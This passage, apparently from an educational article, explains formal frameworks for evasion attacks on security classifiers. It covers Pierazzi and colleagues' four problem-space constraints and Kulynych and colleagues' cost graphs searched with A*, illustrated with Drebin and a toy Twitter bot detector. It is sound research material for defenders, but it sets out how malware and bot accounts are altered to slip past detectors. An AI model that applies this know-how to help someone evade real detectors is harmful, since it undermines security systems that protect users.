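# Formal frameworks for realizable evasion attacks on security classifiers

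## Evasion attacks, real files and feature vectors

In an evasion attack, an adversary alters a malicious object so that a trained classifier labels it harmless. The object might be a PDF that carries an exploit, an Android app that steals messages, or a social-media account that a program runs to spread a link. The adversary leaves the classifier itself alone. (Corrupting the examples from which a classifier learns is a different attack, called poisoning.)

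Much of the theory of evasion was developed for images, where the object and the numbers that the classifier computes on are nearly the same thing. An attacker who changes the brightness of some pixels still has an image. For files, programs and accounts, the classifier works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that another program extracts from the object. An attacker who finds a harmless-looking feature vector still needs a file that produces it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) noted in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, roughly 40 concerned malware, and many of those dealt only with feature vectors.

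### From artifact to verdict

A classifier judges a real object, called the artifact z. The set of all artifacts of one kind is the problem space Z. A feature mapping φ turns the artifact into a feature vector x = φ(z), a list of n numbers, and the possible vectors make up the feature space X. The classifier computes a score f(x) and compares it with a threshold. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for Android malware at zero, so an app with a score above zero counts as malicious and any other app counts as legitimate.

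In the simplest case, the score is a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, which sums the features using fixed weights w and adds a constant b.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, illustrate the problem with a toy detector of Twitter bots that takes two inputs, the age of an account and the number of replies to its tweets. A third input makes the toy more useful: whether the account links to the site that the bot exists to promote. Let the age a run from 0 to 5 and the replies r from 0 to 2, and let l be 1 if the link is there and 0 if not. The score is

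s = 4 + 2l − a − 2r

and the detector flags an account when s is above 0. Age and replies count in an account's favour, the link against it. A fresh bot account, with a = 0, r = 0 and l = 1, scores 6, so the detector flags it.

Drebin, a detector of Android malware, has the same form on a much larger scale. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues describe it in *Drebin* (2017), a paper first presented in 2014. The program reads an app without running it. It collects strings of eight kinds, including permissions, network addresses and API calls (requests to the operating system), from the compiled code and the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Every distinct string is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The paper's collection of apps yielded about 545,000 features. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the plane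 that separates two classes by the widest margin, learns the weights, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains.

In tests on 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples, Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Scano and colleagues measured lower detection rates, 85% and 77%, on two later datasets. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) still calls Drebin's feature set the de facto standard in the field.

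### Attacking the numbers

Once a classifier is a function on vectors, evading it becomes a problem in optimisation. Pierazzi and colleagues give the standard form. Suppose the classifier computes a score h_i(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. For a target class t, the attack objective is

f_t(x) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x) − h_t(x)

which is the lead of the best rival class over the target. It falls below zero when the classifier puts x in class t. With two classes, and the score of the harmless class fixed at zero, f_t is simply the malware score. In the toy it is s, except that a tie at exactly zero also goes in the account's favour.

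A feature-space attack looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the features, that solves

minimise f_t(x + δ) subject to δ ⊨ Ω

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω is the set of feature-space constraints, which limit how the vector may change. Some constraints cap the overall size of δ. Others restrict single features, for example by letting a count rise but not fall. The attack succeeds if the minimum is below zero, or below −κ for an attacker who wants a safety margin κ.

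Attackers usually solve this by gradient descent, moving in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) does this for PDF malware, using counts of keywords in the file as features. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so Ω only lets the counts rise, up to a maximum total number of additions. Against a linear SVM the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack raises the feature with the most favourable weight until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade detection.

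A linear detector is brittle in this way when a few features have most of the weight. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) built Sec-SVM, a hardened variant of Drebin that differs from the ordinary SVM only in that training keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. Changing K binary features can lower a linear score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. If no weight exceeds 0.2, the cap that Pierazzi and colleagues chose for their own version, an attacker whose sample scores 3 has to change at least 15 features. Demontis and colleagues expected that so many changes would often be impossible without breaking the malware. The drawback is that the model spreads its decision over many features, some of them redundant.

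How well an attacker can aim also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the features, the learning algorithm, the training data and the learned weights, and can compute the gradient directly. Demontis and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice but useful as an upper bound on the damage. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and typically learns about the detector by submitting artifacts and observing its output. The black-box attacker in Scano and colleagues' experiments receives the detector's score, whereas McFadden and colleagues allow only the verdict, malicious or benign. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and can train a substitute classifier and attack that. Biggio and colleagues found that a substitute trained on only 100 PDFs led to evasion almost as often as full knowledge did.

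### Why a vector is not a file

Biggio and colleagues argued that an attacker could build PDFs to match the optimised feature vectors, because their feature mapping was easy to reverse. If the optimisation calls for three more occurrences of a keyword, the attacker can add them. They warned that other mappings, such as those that count short overlapping sequences (n-grams), are much harder to reverse.

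For most security classifiers, an attacker who has the vector x + δ has no general way to compute an artifact z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Part of the reason is that φ discards information. In the toy example, every possible account maps to one of 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 feature vectors. The vector (0, 0, 1) does not specify what the account is called or what it posts.

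A feature vector may also correspond to no real file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a PDF detector with one feature for the presence of a certain object and another for file size. An optimiser can switch the object on and reduce the size in the same step, but an attacker who adds the object and changes nothing else gets a larger file. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes the same problem for classifiers that identify a program's author. Some of their features describe the program's syntax tree, and a vector can combine them in ways the programming language forbids.

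Quiring and colleagues stress that the opposite direction is difficult too, because an attacker who edits the source code cannot easily foresee how the feature vector will change. In one of their examples, moving a single variable declaration down a few lines changes a whole series of features because it alters the surrounding syntax. Some mappings also reweight features against one another, which spreads the effect of a small edit further. This weakens the case for Sec-SVM somewhat, because requiring at least 15 changed features is less demanding if one edit can change several at once.

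An attacker can sometimes manage without an inverse of the feature mapping. In image classification, the mapping from pixels to a network's internal features often has no inverse, but it is differentiable, so an attacker can use the gradient to learn which pixels to alter. The mapping from a program's code to its extracted features has no derivative, since an app either contains a string or does not. The attacker therefore has to try transformations, which are operations that turn one artifact into another, and check how each one changes the features.

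Changing a binary feature also carries different risks in each direction. McFadden and colleagues explain that turning a 0 into a 1 means adding the corresponding permission or call to the app, while turning a 1 into a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. Demontis and colleagues regard addition as generally safe and removal as hazardous, because an app that loses a permission may lose the function that depended on it. Ω can encode part of this by forbidding certain features from changing from 1 to 0. It cannot directly encode the requirement that the app still run, because that is a property of the app itself rather than its feature vector.

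### What distance measures

Feature-space attacks commonly deal with this gap by keeping the perturbation small, usually as measured by an l_p norm, such as the sum of all the changes or the size of the largest one. This makes sense for images, because a slightly altered picture still looks like the original. Tong and colleagues point out that for malware, distance in feature space is not a reliable measure of whether function is preserved. An attacker can move a program a long way in feature space without affecting what it does by inserting no-ops, which are instructions that do nothing. Deleting a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF barely moves the vector but may disable the attack.

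The bot detector shows both failures. Count each unit change in a feature as one step.

| Age a | Replies r | Link l | Score s | Flagged? | Steps from start | Promotes the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | no | 3 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 | no | 7 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | no | 8 | no |

The nearest vector that evades the detector is three steps away, and it belongs to an account with no link. Gradient descent leads directly to it, because a reply and the removal of the link each lower the score by 2, while a step of age lowers it by only 1. An attacker who minimises the score, constrained only by the range of each feature, ends up in the last row, again without the link. Both accounts would pass the detector but be useless to their owner. The shortest evasion that keeps the link takes four steps, and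 an account seven steps away promotes the site just as well.

Biggio and colleagues wanted distance to reflect the attacker's effort, and in spam filtering, limiting the number of altered words also helps preserve the message. Distance is mathematically convenient too. Tong and colleagues observe that essentially all methods for making classifiers robust rely on feature-space models of this kind, so a flaw in these models could carry over into the defences.

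### Four accounts of a valid attack

Tong and colleagues use the term "realizable attack" only for an attack that transforms the artifact itself and preserves its function. Researchers broadly agree that this is the threat that matters, but they disagree about what makes an attack valid and whether studying such attacks requires building the artifact.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on the altered artifact: the attacker must be able to produce it with the available transformations, and it must keep its original behaviour, look ordinary to a human inspector and survive automated preprocessing such as dead-code removal. Kulynych and colleagues represent the attacker's possible moves as a graph and assign each move a cost. A valid attack is one the attacker can reach from the starting example, and a classifier's security is the lowest cost of reaching a misclassified example. Tong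 and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with training robust classifiers, consider a feature-space model good enough if it holds the conserved features fixed. These are the features an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. Scano and colleagues require only that the attacker can build the artifact, that it evades the detector and that it still works. They do not strictly require it to pass human inspection or survive preprocessing.

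The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a model good enough for training a detector may poorly describe what an attacker can build. But several disputed points are open to proof or experiment, including whether an attacker can predict the unintended feature changes a transformation causes, under what conditions an attack must exist, and what sort of test establishes that altered malware still behaves as before. Researchers can also train a classifier against feature vectors and then measure how it performs against real files. Assumptions about the attacker's goals matter more in deciding whether an attack must fool a person and whether its cost belongs in the definition of validity.

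## First position: a valid attack satisfies four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues' checklist is the most elaborate of the four accounts. Earlier papers had mentioned its four constraints, but none had set them out together. An attack's designer is supposed to define all four in advance, so that others can see what the attack achieves and compare it with other attacks.

### Transformations

A transformation T takes an artifact z and returns another artifact, T(z) = z′. Pierazzi and colleagues adapt the definition from compiler engineering, where programs rewrite other programs. A transformation may add, remove or modify something, and they treat modification as removal combined with addition. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it harder to analyse, counts as a modification.

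Most attacks take several steps. A transformation sequence

T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₂ ∘ T₁

applies T₁ to the original artifact, T₂ to the result, and so on. Written without a subscript, T stands for the whole sequence.

Each step starts from a real file or account and yields another, so the attacker no longer has to find a file that matches a feature vector. But the problem space Z also includes apps that crash on launch, so the constraints have to exclude them.

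### Available transformations

The set 𝒯 contains the transformations the attacker can perform, and T ∈ 𝒯 means every step of the sequence T comes from this set. For example, an attacker who modifies images might be able to change any pixel as long as its value stays between 0 and 255, while one who modifies programs might only be able to insert calls that have no effect.

In the toy bot detector, the account's owner can wait, which raises the age a by one step, or obtain a reply, which raises the count r. The owner can also delete the link or put it back. Only the platform can change the registration date, so 𝒯 contains no transformation that immediately makes a new account old.

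The definition covers automated transformations. This suits the threat Pierazzi and colleagues consider, which is a service that produces thousands of evasive malware samples. Read strictly, the definition excludes an attack in which a skilled programmer spends a week reworking one sample by hand.

### Preserved semantics

An altered program should still do what the original did. The natural definition is that both programs behave the same on every possible input, but no general procedure can check this. Given any program Q, we can build one program that runs Q and stops, and another that runs Q, prints the word "done" and stops. These two programs behave differently exactly when Q finishes. A procedure that could always decide whether two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

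Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a suite of automated tests, Υ. Each test τ compares two artifacts and returns true or false. With ⟦z⟧^τ standing for the behaviour of z during the test, the original and the altered artifact are equivalent with respect to Υ if

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every τ in Υ

A typical test runs the original and altered programs on the same input and checks that they produce the same output. The suite may also contain tests that have little to do with whether the malware works. For example, an attacker worried about detectors that monitor programs as they run may want the altered program to execute the same sequence of instructions as the original. Υ therefore describes whatever behaviour the attacker wants to preserve.

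An attacker can also preserve semantics by construction, using only transformations that cannot change behaviour, as Quiring and colleagues did for source code. It is possible to prove that one kind of edit, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs, preserves behaviour, even though no procedure can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs.

For the bot, let Υ contain a single test that checks whether both accounts link to the promoted site. The nearest evading vector, (0, 2, 0), fails because that account has lost its link. An account that keeps the link and never posts again passes. If the owner also cares about activity and adds a test that compares posts per day, that account fails too. Adding a test can only shrink the set of valid attacks, so saying that an attack "preserves semantics" means little until its designer names the tests.

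### Plausibility

Plausibility has its own set of tests, Π. Each test π examines one artifact and returns 1 if the artifact looks to a human being like an ordinary member of its kind. The condition is

π(T(z)) = 1 for every π in Π

Pierazzi and colleagues regard plausibility as more subjective than semantics and often hard to check automatically. Researchers have commonly assessed it through user studies with people who know the domain. Quiring and colleagues did this for altered source code, as did the designers of eyeglass frames that fool face recognition for their frames.

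Such tests also tend to be left to people for another reason. If a program could reliably tell contrived artifacts from ordinary ones, the defender could run it alongside the classifier, and the attacker would have to evade it as well. Π therefore mostly covers what a person would notice but the defender's software would miss.

But human judges are too slow to inspect every candidate in a search that tries thousands. An attacker can have people inspect a sample of the finished artifacts, or choose transformations that seldom produce anything odd. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to do the latter in their own Android attack, which transplants code from real apps.

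In the bot detector, φ counts replies regardless of their content. Two replies made of random letters lower the score by 4, just as two sensible replies would, but a moderator who opened the account would see the difference at once.

### Robustness to preprocessing

A classifier usually sits inside a larger system, and other software may process an artifact before the classifier sees it. An image service may compress a picture, and a malware scanner may prune code that can never run. In the 2020 version of the framework, Λ is the set of such operations that the attack should withstand. Each operator A takes an artifact and returns an artifact, and the condition is

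A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

In other words, the preprocessing must leave the altered artifact exactly as it was.

The argument for this constraint is that preprocessing tends to remove features that separate malicious from harmless examples only by accident. A classifier can learn such features because it uses whatever separates the two classes in its training data. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a PDF classifier that relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, as researchers discovered when they attacked it. Such a feature is easy for an attacker to exploit and just as easy for a defender to neutralise. Similarly, Quiring and colleagues deliberately left source code layout features, such as tabs and spaces, out of their attack because anyone can reformat a program.

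Pierazzi and colleagues call these features brittle and expect them to change first when someone improves the model. They accept that an attack may need to exploit them to expose a classifier's weakness, but they consider an attack stronger if it works without them. They criticize an earlier Android attack for relying on such features, because it added manifest entries that a check for unused permissions could remove.

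This is a good argument about how long an attack will last, but less clearly one about whether the attack is valid. Malware that evades today's detector through a brittle feature has still evaded it, and may do its damage before anybody retrains the model. Pierazzi and colleagues make the requirement part of the definition, so an attack that fails it counts as invalid rather than weak. The constraint is easier to justify when the defender already runs the operation in question, because an attack that the operation disables then fails today.

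In the bot example, suppose the platform keeps a list of known bots and deletes their replies before it computes the features. This deletion is an operator A, and any replies the owner buys from a known bot have no effect on the features.

### The full problem

Together the four parts make up the problem-space constraints

Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}

and T(z) ⊨ Γ means that the altered artifact satisfies all of them. Pierazzi and colleagues then define a problem-space attack as the following optimisation problem:

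minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) over T ∈ 𝒯

subject to

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every τ in Υ

π(T(z)) = 1 for every π in Π

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

As in feature-space attacks, the attacker succeeds by pushing the objective f_t below zero, but now searches over sequences of operations instead of lists of numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues write the resulting vector φ(T(z)) as x + δ* + η, where δ* is the best perturbation found in feature space and η represents the side-effect features, the changes the attacker did not seek but had to accept to keep the artifact valid.

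The old feature-space constraints Ω now follow from Γ, which Pierazzi and colleagues write as Γ ⊢ Ω. In the toy example, age and replies can only rise because no transformation in 𝒯 lowers them, and the link feature must stay at 1 because Υ requires the link. An optimiser that works on feature vectors can enforce these constraints, but it can't enforce a rule that replies must make sense, because the vector doesn't include their content. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of requiring an app's size to resemble that of ordinary apps, which may also be impossible to enforce on the features.

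Five altered versions of the bot account all evade the detector. They show how much an attack's validity depends on the part of Γ that cannot be expressed as a vector.

| What the owner does | Vector (a, r, l) | Score | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits five steps, obtains two sensible replies, deletes the link | (5, 2, 0) | −5 | Υ |
| Backdates the registration by five steps, obtains two sensible replies | (5, 2, 1) | −3 | 𝒯 |
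| Waits five steps, obtains two replies of random letters | (5, 2, 1) | −3 | Π |
| Waits five steps, obtains two sensible replies, one of them from a known bot | (5, 2, 1) | −3 | Λ |
| Waits five steps, obtains two sensible replies from ordinary accounts | (5, 2, 1) | −3 | none |

Four of the accounts have the same feature vector and score, but only one is a valid attack. Someone who tested the detector on vectors alone could not tell them apart.

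Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways to search for a solution. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts by making random changes to the artifact, then uses their effect on the score to choose further changes. Examples are genetic programming and the Monte Carlo tree search that Quiring and colleagues adapted. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker first works out which features should change, then looks for transformations that approximately produce those changes. Some attacks combine the two. The strategies differ in effectiveness and in the resources they need, but Pierazzi and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

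The objective does not include the time or other resources an attack uses. Under it, the owner in the toy example should prefer a valid account that waits five steps and scores −3 to a valid one that waits two steps and scores 0, however impatient the owner is. A resource budget can enter the problem only indirectly, for instance by limiting which transformations count as available.

The framework also leaves open how strict each constraint should be. If Π contains no tests, every artifact satisfies it. Scano and colleagues, who do not require an attack to pass human inspection, could describe their position in this notation by leaving Π empty. Two attacks that both satisfy Γ may therefore have met very different standards, so a success rate measured under the framework can be interpreted only alongside the particular 𝒯, Υ, Π and Λ used. Pierazzi and colleagues believe that their list of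 constraints captures the state of the art, but they do not claim to have proved it complete, and they invite others to add to it.

### Unchanged by the filter, or still effective after it

The preprocessing formula excludes any account that the platform's filter changes, even if the attack still works. In the fourth row of the table, the account has age 5, two replies and its link. The filter deletes the reply from the known bot, so the account reaches the classifier with one reply and a score of 4 + 2 − 5 − 2 = −1. The link still works and the detector still lets the account through, but the definition excludes the account because A(T(z)) is not equal to T(z).

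An alternative is to judge the filtered artifact by what it can do. For a filter A, the condition becomes

f_t(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0

and

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦A(T(z))⟧^τ for every τ in Υ

so the filtered artifact must still evade the classifier and still behave like the original. Any successful attack that meets the equality condition meets this one as well, because filtering leaves it as it was. The account with the doomed reply shows that the reverse does not hold. Had the same owner waited only two steps, the deletion would have raised the score from 0 to 2, and both conditions would have rejected the account.

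The equality condition also causes problems for artifacts that the filter would have changed even without an attack. Many ordinary programs contain dead code. If a piece of malware contained some before the attack, a filter that strips dead code changes it, and an attacker who only adds things can never satisfy the condition. Pierazzi and colleagues anticipate this in their 2019 preprint and suggest considering only what the attacker's transformations introduced, but the condition as written does not include that restriction. The problem is worse for image compression, which usually changes some of a photograph's pixels whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so a literal reading would exclude nearly every image.

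Some attacks even depend on the preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues mention image-scaling attacks, in which a picture looks like one thing at full size and another after the system shrinks it for the classifier. These attacks work because A(T(z)) differs from T(z).

Still, equality has advantages that a test of outcomes lacks. A researcher can check it without querying the classifier, and the result remains true when the defender replaces the model. If each of several filters leaves an artifact unchanged, then so does running all of them, in any order. But an artifact that evades detection after each filter separately may be detected after the filters are combined. Suppose one filter deletes the first of the bot's two replies and another deletes the second. Either deletion alone leaves the score at −1, but together they raise it to 1, and the detector flags the account. An outcome-based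 condition therefore has to apply to the whole chain of filters, in the order the system runs them.

A trace can matter even if removing it does not harm the attack. A platform that deletes a known bot's reply could also flag the account that received it, on that basis alone. Unlike the outcome-based condition, equality rules out this risk for the filters in Λ.

How much the two conditions differ in practice depends on what the attacker knows. Many clean-up filters change nothing on a second pass, so that A(A(z)) = A(z). An attacker who can run such a filter can submit A(T(z)) in place of T(z). This cleaned version satisfies the equality, and if it still works, evades and looks ordinary, it is valid under either condition. The conditions then differ on which file is a valid attack, but under both the malware can evade. Similarly, the bot's owner could have left out the reply that the filter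 removed and still scored −1. But the attacker has to know the filter to do this, and a bot's owner may not know which accounts are on the platform's list.

Equality is therefore best treated as a sufficient condition for surviving preprocessing. It suits a designer who wants to be sure that an attack will survive. A defender who uses it to count the attacks that would get through an existing system gets a lower bound, because some of the artifacts it excludes would also have succeeded.

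### One constraint under two names

The equation makes more sense given the constraint's original name, "absent artifacts", which Pierazzi and colleagues used in the 2019 preprint. There, "artifact" means a trace that processing leaves behind. Their examples include redundant code, undeclared variables and missing references in programs, and pixel noise that a filter could easily remove. Λ was then a set of such traces, and a single operator, A_Λ, removed them. An altered object was free of traces if A_Λ(T(z)) = T(z). Equality is the right test for this requirement because a trace is either present or absent.

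The 2020 conference version renamed the constraint "robustness to preprocessing" and redefined Λ as a set of operations, but kept the form of the equation. The new name fits the old formula less well, because robustness ordinarily means that something still works after a process, which is closer to the outcome-based condition. Redefining Λ was a real but modest change, because stripping out a list of traces is itself a preprocessing operation.

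The framework's journal version, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, went back to the name "absent artifacts" for the constraint that the 2020 paper called robustness to preprocessing. Its abstract otherwise lists the same four constraints and mentions no revision to any of them. It also describes the limitations of earlier attacks as ones of "semantics and artifacts", replacing the 2020 paper's "semantics and preprocessing robustness". The constraint's name seems to have changed, but not much of its content. The article presents its study of adversarial training as a third contribution, alongside the formalisation and the Android attack.

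## Second position: a valid attack is one the attacker can reach and afford

An attack can satisfy all four constraints of the first position and still cost more than anyone would pay. Kulynych and colleagues build their account of evasion around that cost. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) trace this approach to papers from 2005 and 2006, and note that researchers largely abandoned it for mathematical distances after they discovered adversarial examples for image classifiers.

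### The transformation graph

A transformation graph 𝒢 = (V, E, ω) represents what the attacker can do. Each node in V is an example the attacker could produce, each edge in E is a move from one example to another, and ω assigns each edge a positive cost. Edges are directed, so a graph can allow an account's age to increase but not decrease. The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs, and C(x, x′) is the lowest cost of any path from x to x′.

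The attacker can stop at any node that meets the goal. For a bot that has to pass as a person, the goal predicate is

goal(x′) is true when σ(f(x′)) ≤ 1 − l

where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts the classifier's score into a probability that the account is a bot, and l is the confidence the attacker wants. At l = 0.5 a score of zero is enough. At l = 0.75 the probability has to fall to 25%, which takes a score of about −1.1.

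The minimal adversarial cost of an example x is then

c* = min C(x, x′) over all x′ in V for which goal(x′) is true

A higher c* means a more secure classifier, at least for that example. If no path leads to a node that meets the goal, no attack exists.

In this framework, an artifact is valid if the attacker can reach it through the graph, so the designer expresses most constraints on the artifact by leaving out edges. If deleting the link would make the bot useless, the designer leaves out every edge that deletes it. This is slightly too strict when a requirement applies only to the finished account, because it excludes routes where the owner removes the link and later restores it. In that case, the designer can keep those edges and add "has the link" to the goal predicate.

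Some requirements have to be expressed as restrictions on the nodes, rather than through the edges or the goal. For example, a program may look ordinary with one inserted function call but not with a thousand, so a limit on the total has to restrict the nodes. A designer could express plausibility or resistance to preprocessing this way, but the framework requires neither. Kireev and colleagues go further by dropping the requirement that an altered example keep its meaning. They count any attack that is feasible, within budget and successful as a valid threat.

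What the attacker has reached also depends on what the nodes are. If they are files or accounts, a path ends in a real artifact. If they are feature vectors, the attacker still has to repeat the moves on a real file or account, and the path is reliable only to the extent that each move changes the features as the graph specifies.

### How the search works

Once an attack is a path, the attacker can use standard graph-search algorithms. Those that Kulynych and colleagues use are versions of best-first search, which works as follows:

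1. Put the starting example on a list of candidates.
2. Take the candidate with the lowest priority value off the list. If it meets the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise expand it: generate every example one move away, compute a priority value for each, and add them to the list.
4. If a new route to a known example is cheaper than the recorded one, update the record, and put the example back on the list if the search has already expanded it.
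5. Return to step 2.

The algorithms differ in the priority value p(v). Let g(v) be the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to v, and let h(v) be a heuristic, an estimate of the cost that remains. Uniform-cost search uses p(v) = g(v) and so explores examples in order of price. Greedy best-first search uses p(v) = h(v) and ignores what the attacker has already spent. A* (pronounced "A star") uses both:

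p(v) = g(v) + h(v)

The paper's table of algorithms gives only the weight of the last edge where it should give g(v). With that formula, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the attack with the lowest total weight. For example, if every edge has weight 1, uniform-cost search would give every candidate the same priority.

The heuristic matters because graphs grow quickly with the number of features. The detector in the paper's main experiment uses 11 numeric features with up to 20 values each, plus six yes-or-no entries for the apps an account posts from, which allows up to 20¹¹ × 2⁶ combinations, or about 10¹⁶. The paper also gives a smaller example, a two-feature bot detector, but overstates the size of its graph at up to 4³⁰ nodes by counting sequences of moves instead of different accounts. If each feature can move up to 30 steps in either direction, there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721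 different accounts.

### Why A* finds a cheapest attack

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. If the heuristic is admissible, the graph is finite and all edge costs are positive, A* returns a minimum-cost attack whenever an attack exists.

To prove it, take a cheapest path from the start to an evading example, with cost c*. At any moment before the search stops, let n be the first example on this path that the search has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. The search has expanded every earlier example on the path at its lowest cost, so it has already found the cheapest way to n, and n is on the candidate list. Because h never overestimates,

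p(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + (cheapest cost from n to the goal) = c*

Suppose the list also contains an evading example that costs more than c*. Its heuristic is zero because it already evades, so its priority equals its cost, which is greater than p(n). The search therefore takes n first and cannot stop at an attack that costs more than c*.

Uniform-cost search is the special case h = 0, which is always admissible but does not guide the search. A useful heuristic is as large as possible without exceeding the true remaining cost.

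### A lower bound from the decision boundary

Kulynych and colleagues obtain such a heuristic from the kind of feature-space calculation that proponents of the first two positions otherwise distrust. Suppose the examples are vectors, and let 𝕊 be a larger set that contains them all, such as the whole continuous space around them. Let d(x) be the length, under some norm, of the shortest change within 𝕊 that takes x across the decision boundary. The crossing point may correspond to no real account, but that doesn't matter for a lower bound, because an attacker who can move anywhere in 𝕊 does at least as well as one who has to land on real examples.

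The paper requires each edge to cost exactly the norm of the change it makes. For a path from x through v₁, …, v_k to an evading example x*,

d(x) ≤ ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ‖v₁ − x‖ + … + ‖x* − v_k‖ = cost of the path

The first step holds because d(x) is the length of the shortest change that evades the classifier. The second follows from the triangle inequality, because a detour is never shorter than the direct line. So h(x) = d(x), set to zero once an example evades, is admissible. The argument also works if edges cost more than the norm of their change, but it fails if some edge costs less, as when a seller gives a discount for a large change.

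For a linear classifier the distance has a closed form,

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. If the attacker pays for the sum of all the changes, ‖w‖* is the largest weight in absolute value. As in the calculation for Sec-SVM, the attacker then needs at least the score divided by that weight.

In the toy bot detector, keep the link in place and let the owner add one step of age or one reply at a time, at a cost of 1 each. The score is then s = 6 − a − 2r. The largest weight is 2, so the lower bound for a fresh account is 6/2 = 3. Three replies would achieve it, but the reply count stops at 2, so the true minimum is the four-step evasion found earlier, with two replies and two steps of age. A* finds it like this:

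| Expanded | Account (a, r) | Cost so far g | Score s | Bound h = s/2 | Priority g + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3rd | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4th | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5th | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6th | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Goal | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The three accounts at 3.5 could come in any order. If ties favour the goal, A* expands six accounts before it stops. Uniform-cost search expands nine, because it has to work through every account with a cost of 3 or less. A tighter 𝕊 that caps replies at 2 would help further by raising the bound at the start to 4, which is exact.

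An attacker who wants a faster search can use ε-weighted A*, which sets p(v) = g(v) + εh(v) with ε > 1. The extra weight on the heuristic draws the search towards examples that seem close to the goal. The proof above still works, except that the example n on the minimum-cost path now has a priority of at most εc*, so the search returns an attack with a cost of at most ε times the minimum. If that attack has cost C, the defender knows that no attack in the graph has a cost below C/ε.

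With ε = 2, the search in the toy example expands only four accounts and still finds the attack that costs 4. However, it guarantees only that the minimum cost is at least 2, which is weaker than the bound of 3 that the owner could compute before searching.

### Twitter bots

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a Twitter bot detector. They used 1,289 accounts that had fewer than 1,000 followers and that people had labelled as bots or humans. They kept 129 of these for testing and trained a logistic regression that reached 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for a random baseline. The attack started from the 41 test accounts that the detector labelled as bots. They divided each numeric feature into up to 20 buckets, and each move shifted one feature to a neighbouring bucket or switched one posting app on or off.

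On average, 2.2 moves were enough to get an account past the detector, and 3.9 were enough to do so with 75% confidence. A* found these attacks, so they are the minimum for this graph. The graph favored the attacker by allowing any feature to change in either direction. It also treated the features as separate, although posting another tweet changes both the number of tweets and the average number of likes per tweet.

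The minimal costs were up to 26 times the continuous distance d(x), and up to 486 times for the high-confidence attack. Continuous space includes points between two buckets, where no real account can lie. A defender who relied on the continuous distance would therefore greatly underestimate the detector's robustness, even against this well-equipped attacker.

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but it sometimes took longer, which the paper attributes to its Python implementation. The choice of norm made a large difference. When cost was the sum of changes, the bound averaged 2.18 and a move cost 2. When cost was the largest single change, the bound averaged 0.059 and a move cost 1. A bound that small barely distinguishes one candidate from another, so A* degenerated into uniform-cost search.

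Weighting the search with ε = 5 made it about a thousand times faster, and for every ε up to 10 all the basic attacks it found still had minimal cost. A few high-confidence attacks cost up to 1.2 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best candidate at each step and offers no guarantee of minimal cost, did equally well. The proof of minimality was of little use to the attacker, who would have found the same accounts without it, but a defender needs it to claim that no cheaper attack exists.

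The minimum number of moves needed to evade detection also depends on the classifier. Between 38% and 74% of the basic attacks fooled four other models trained on the same data, compared with 84% to 100% of the high-confidence attacks. An attacker who can't see the target's weights can therefore improve the odds by using a high-confidence attack, which takes about 3.9 moves instead of 2.2.

### Hiding which website someone visits

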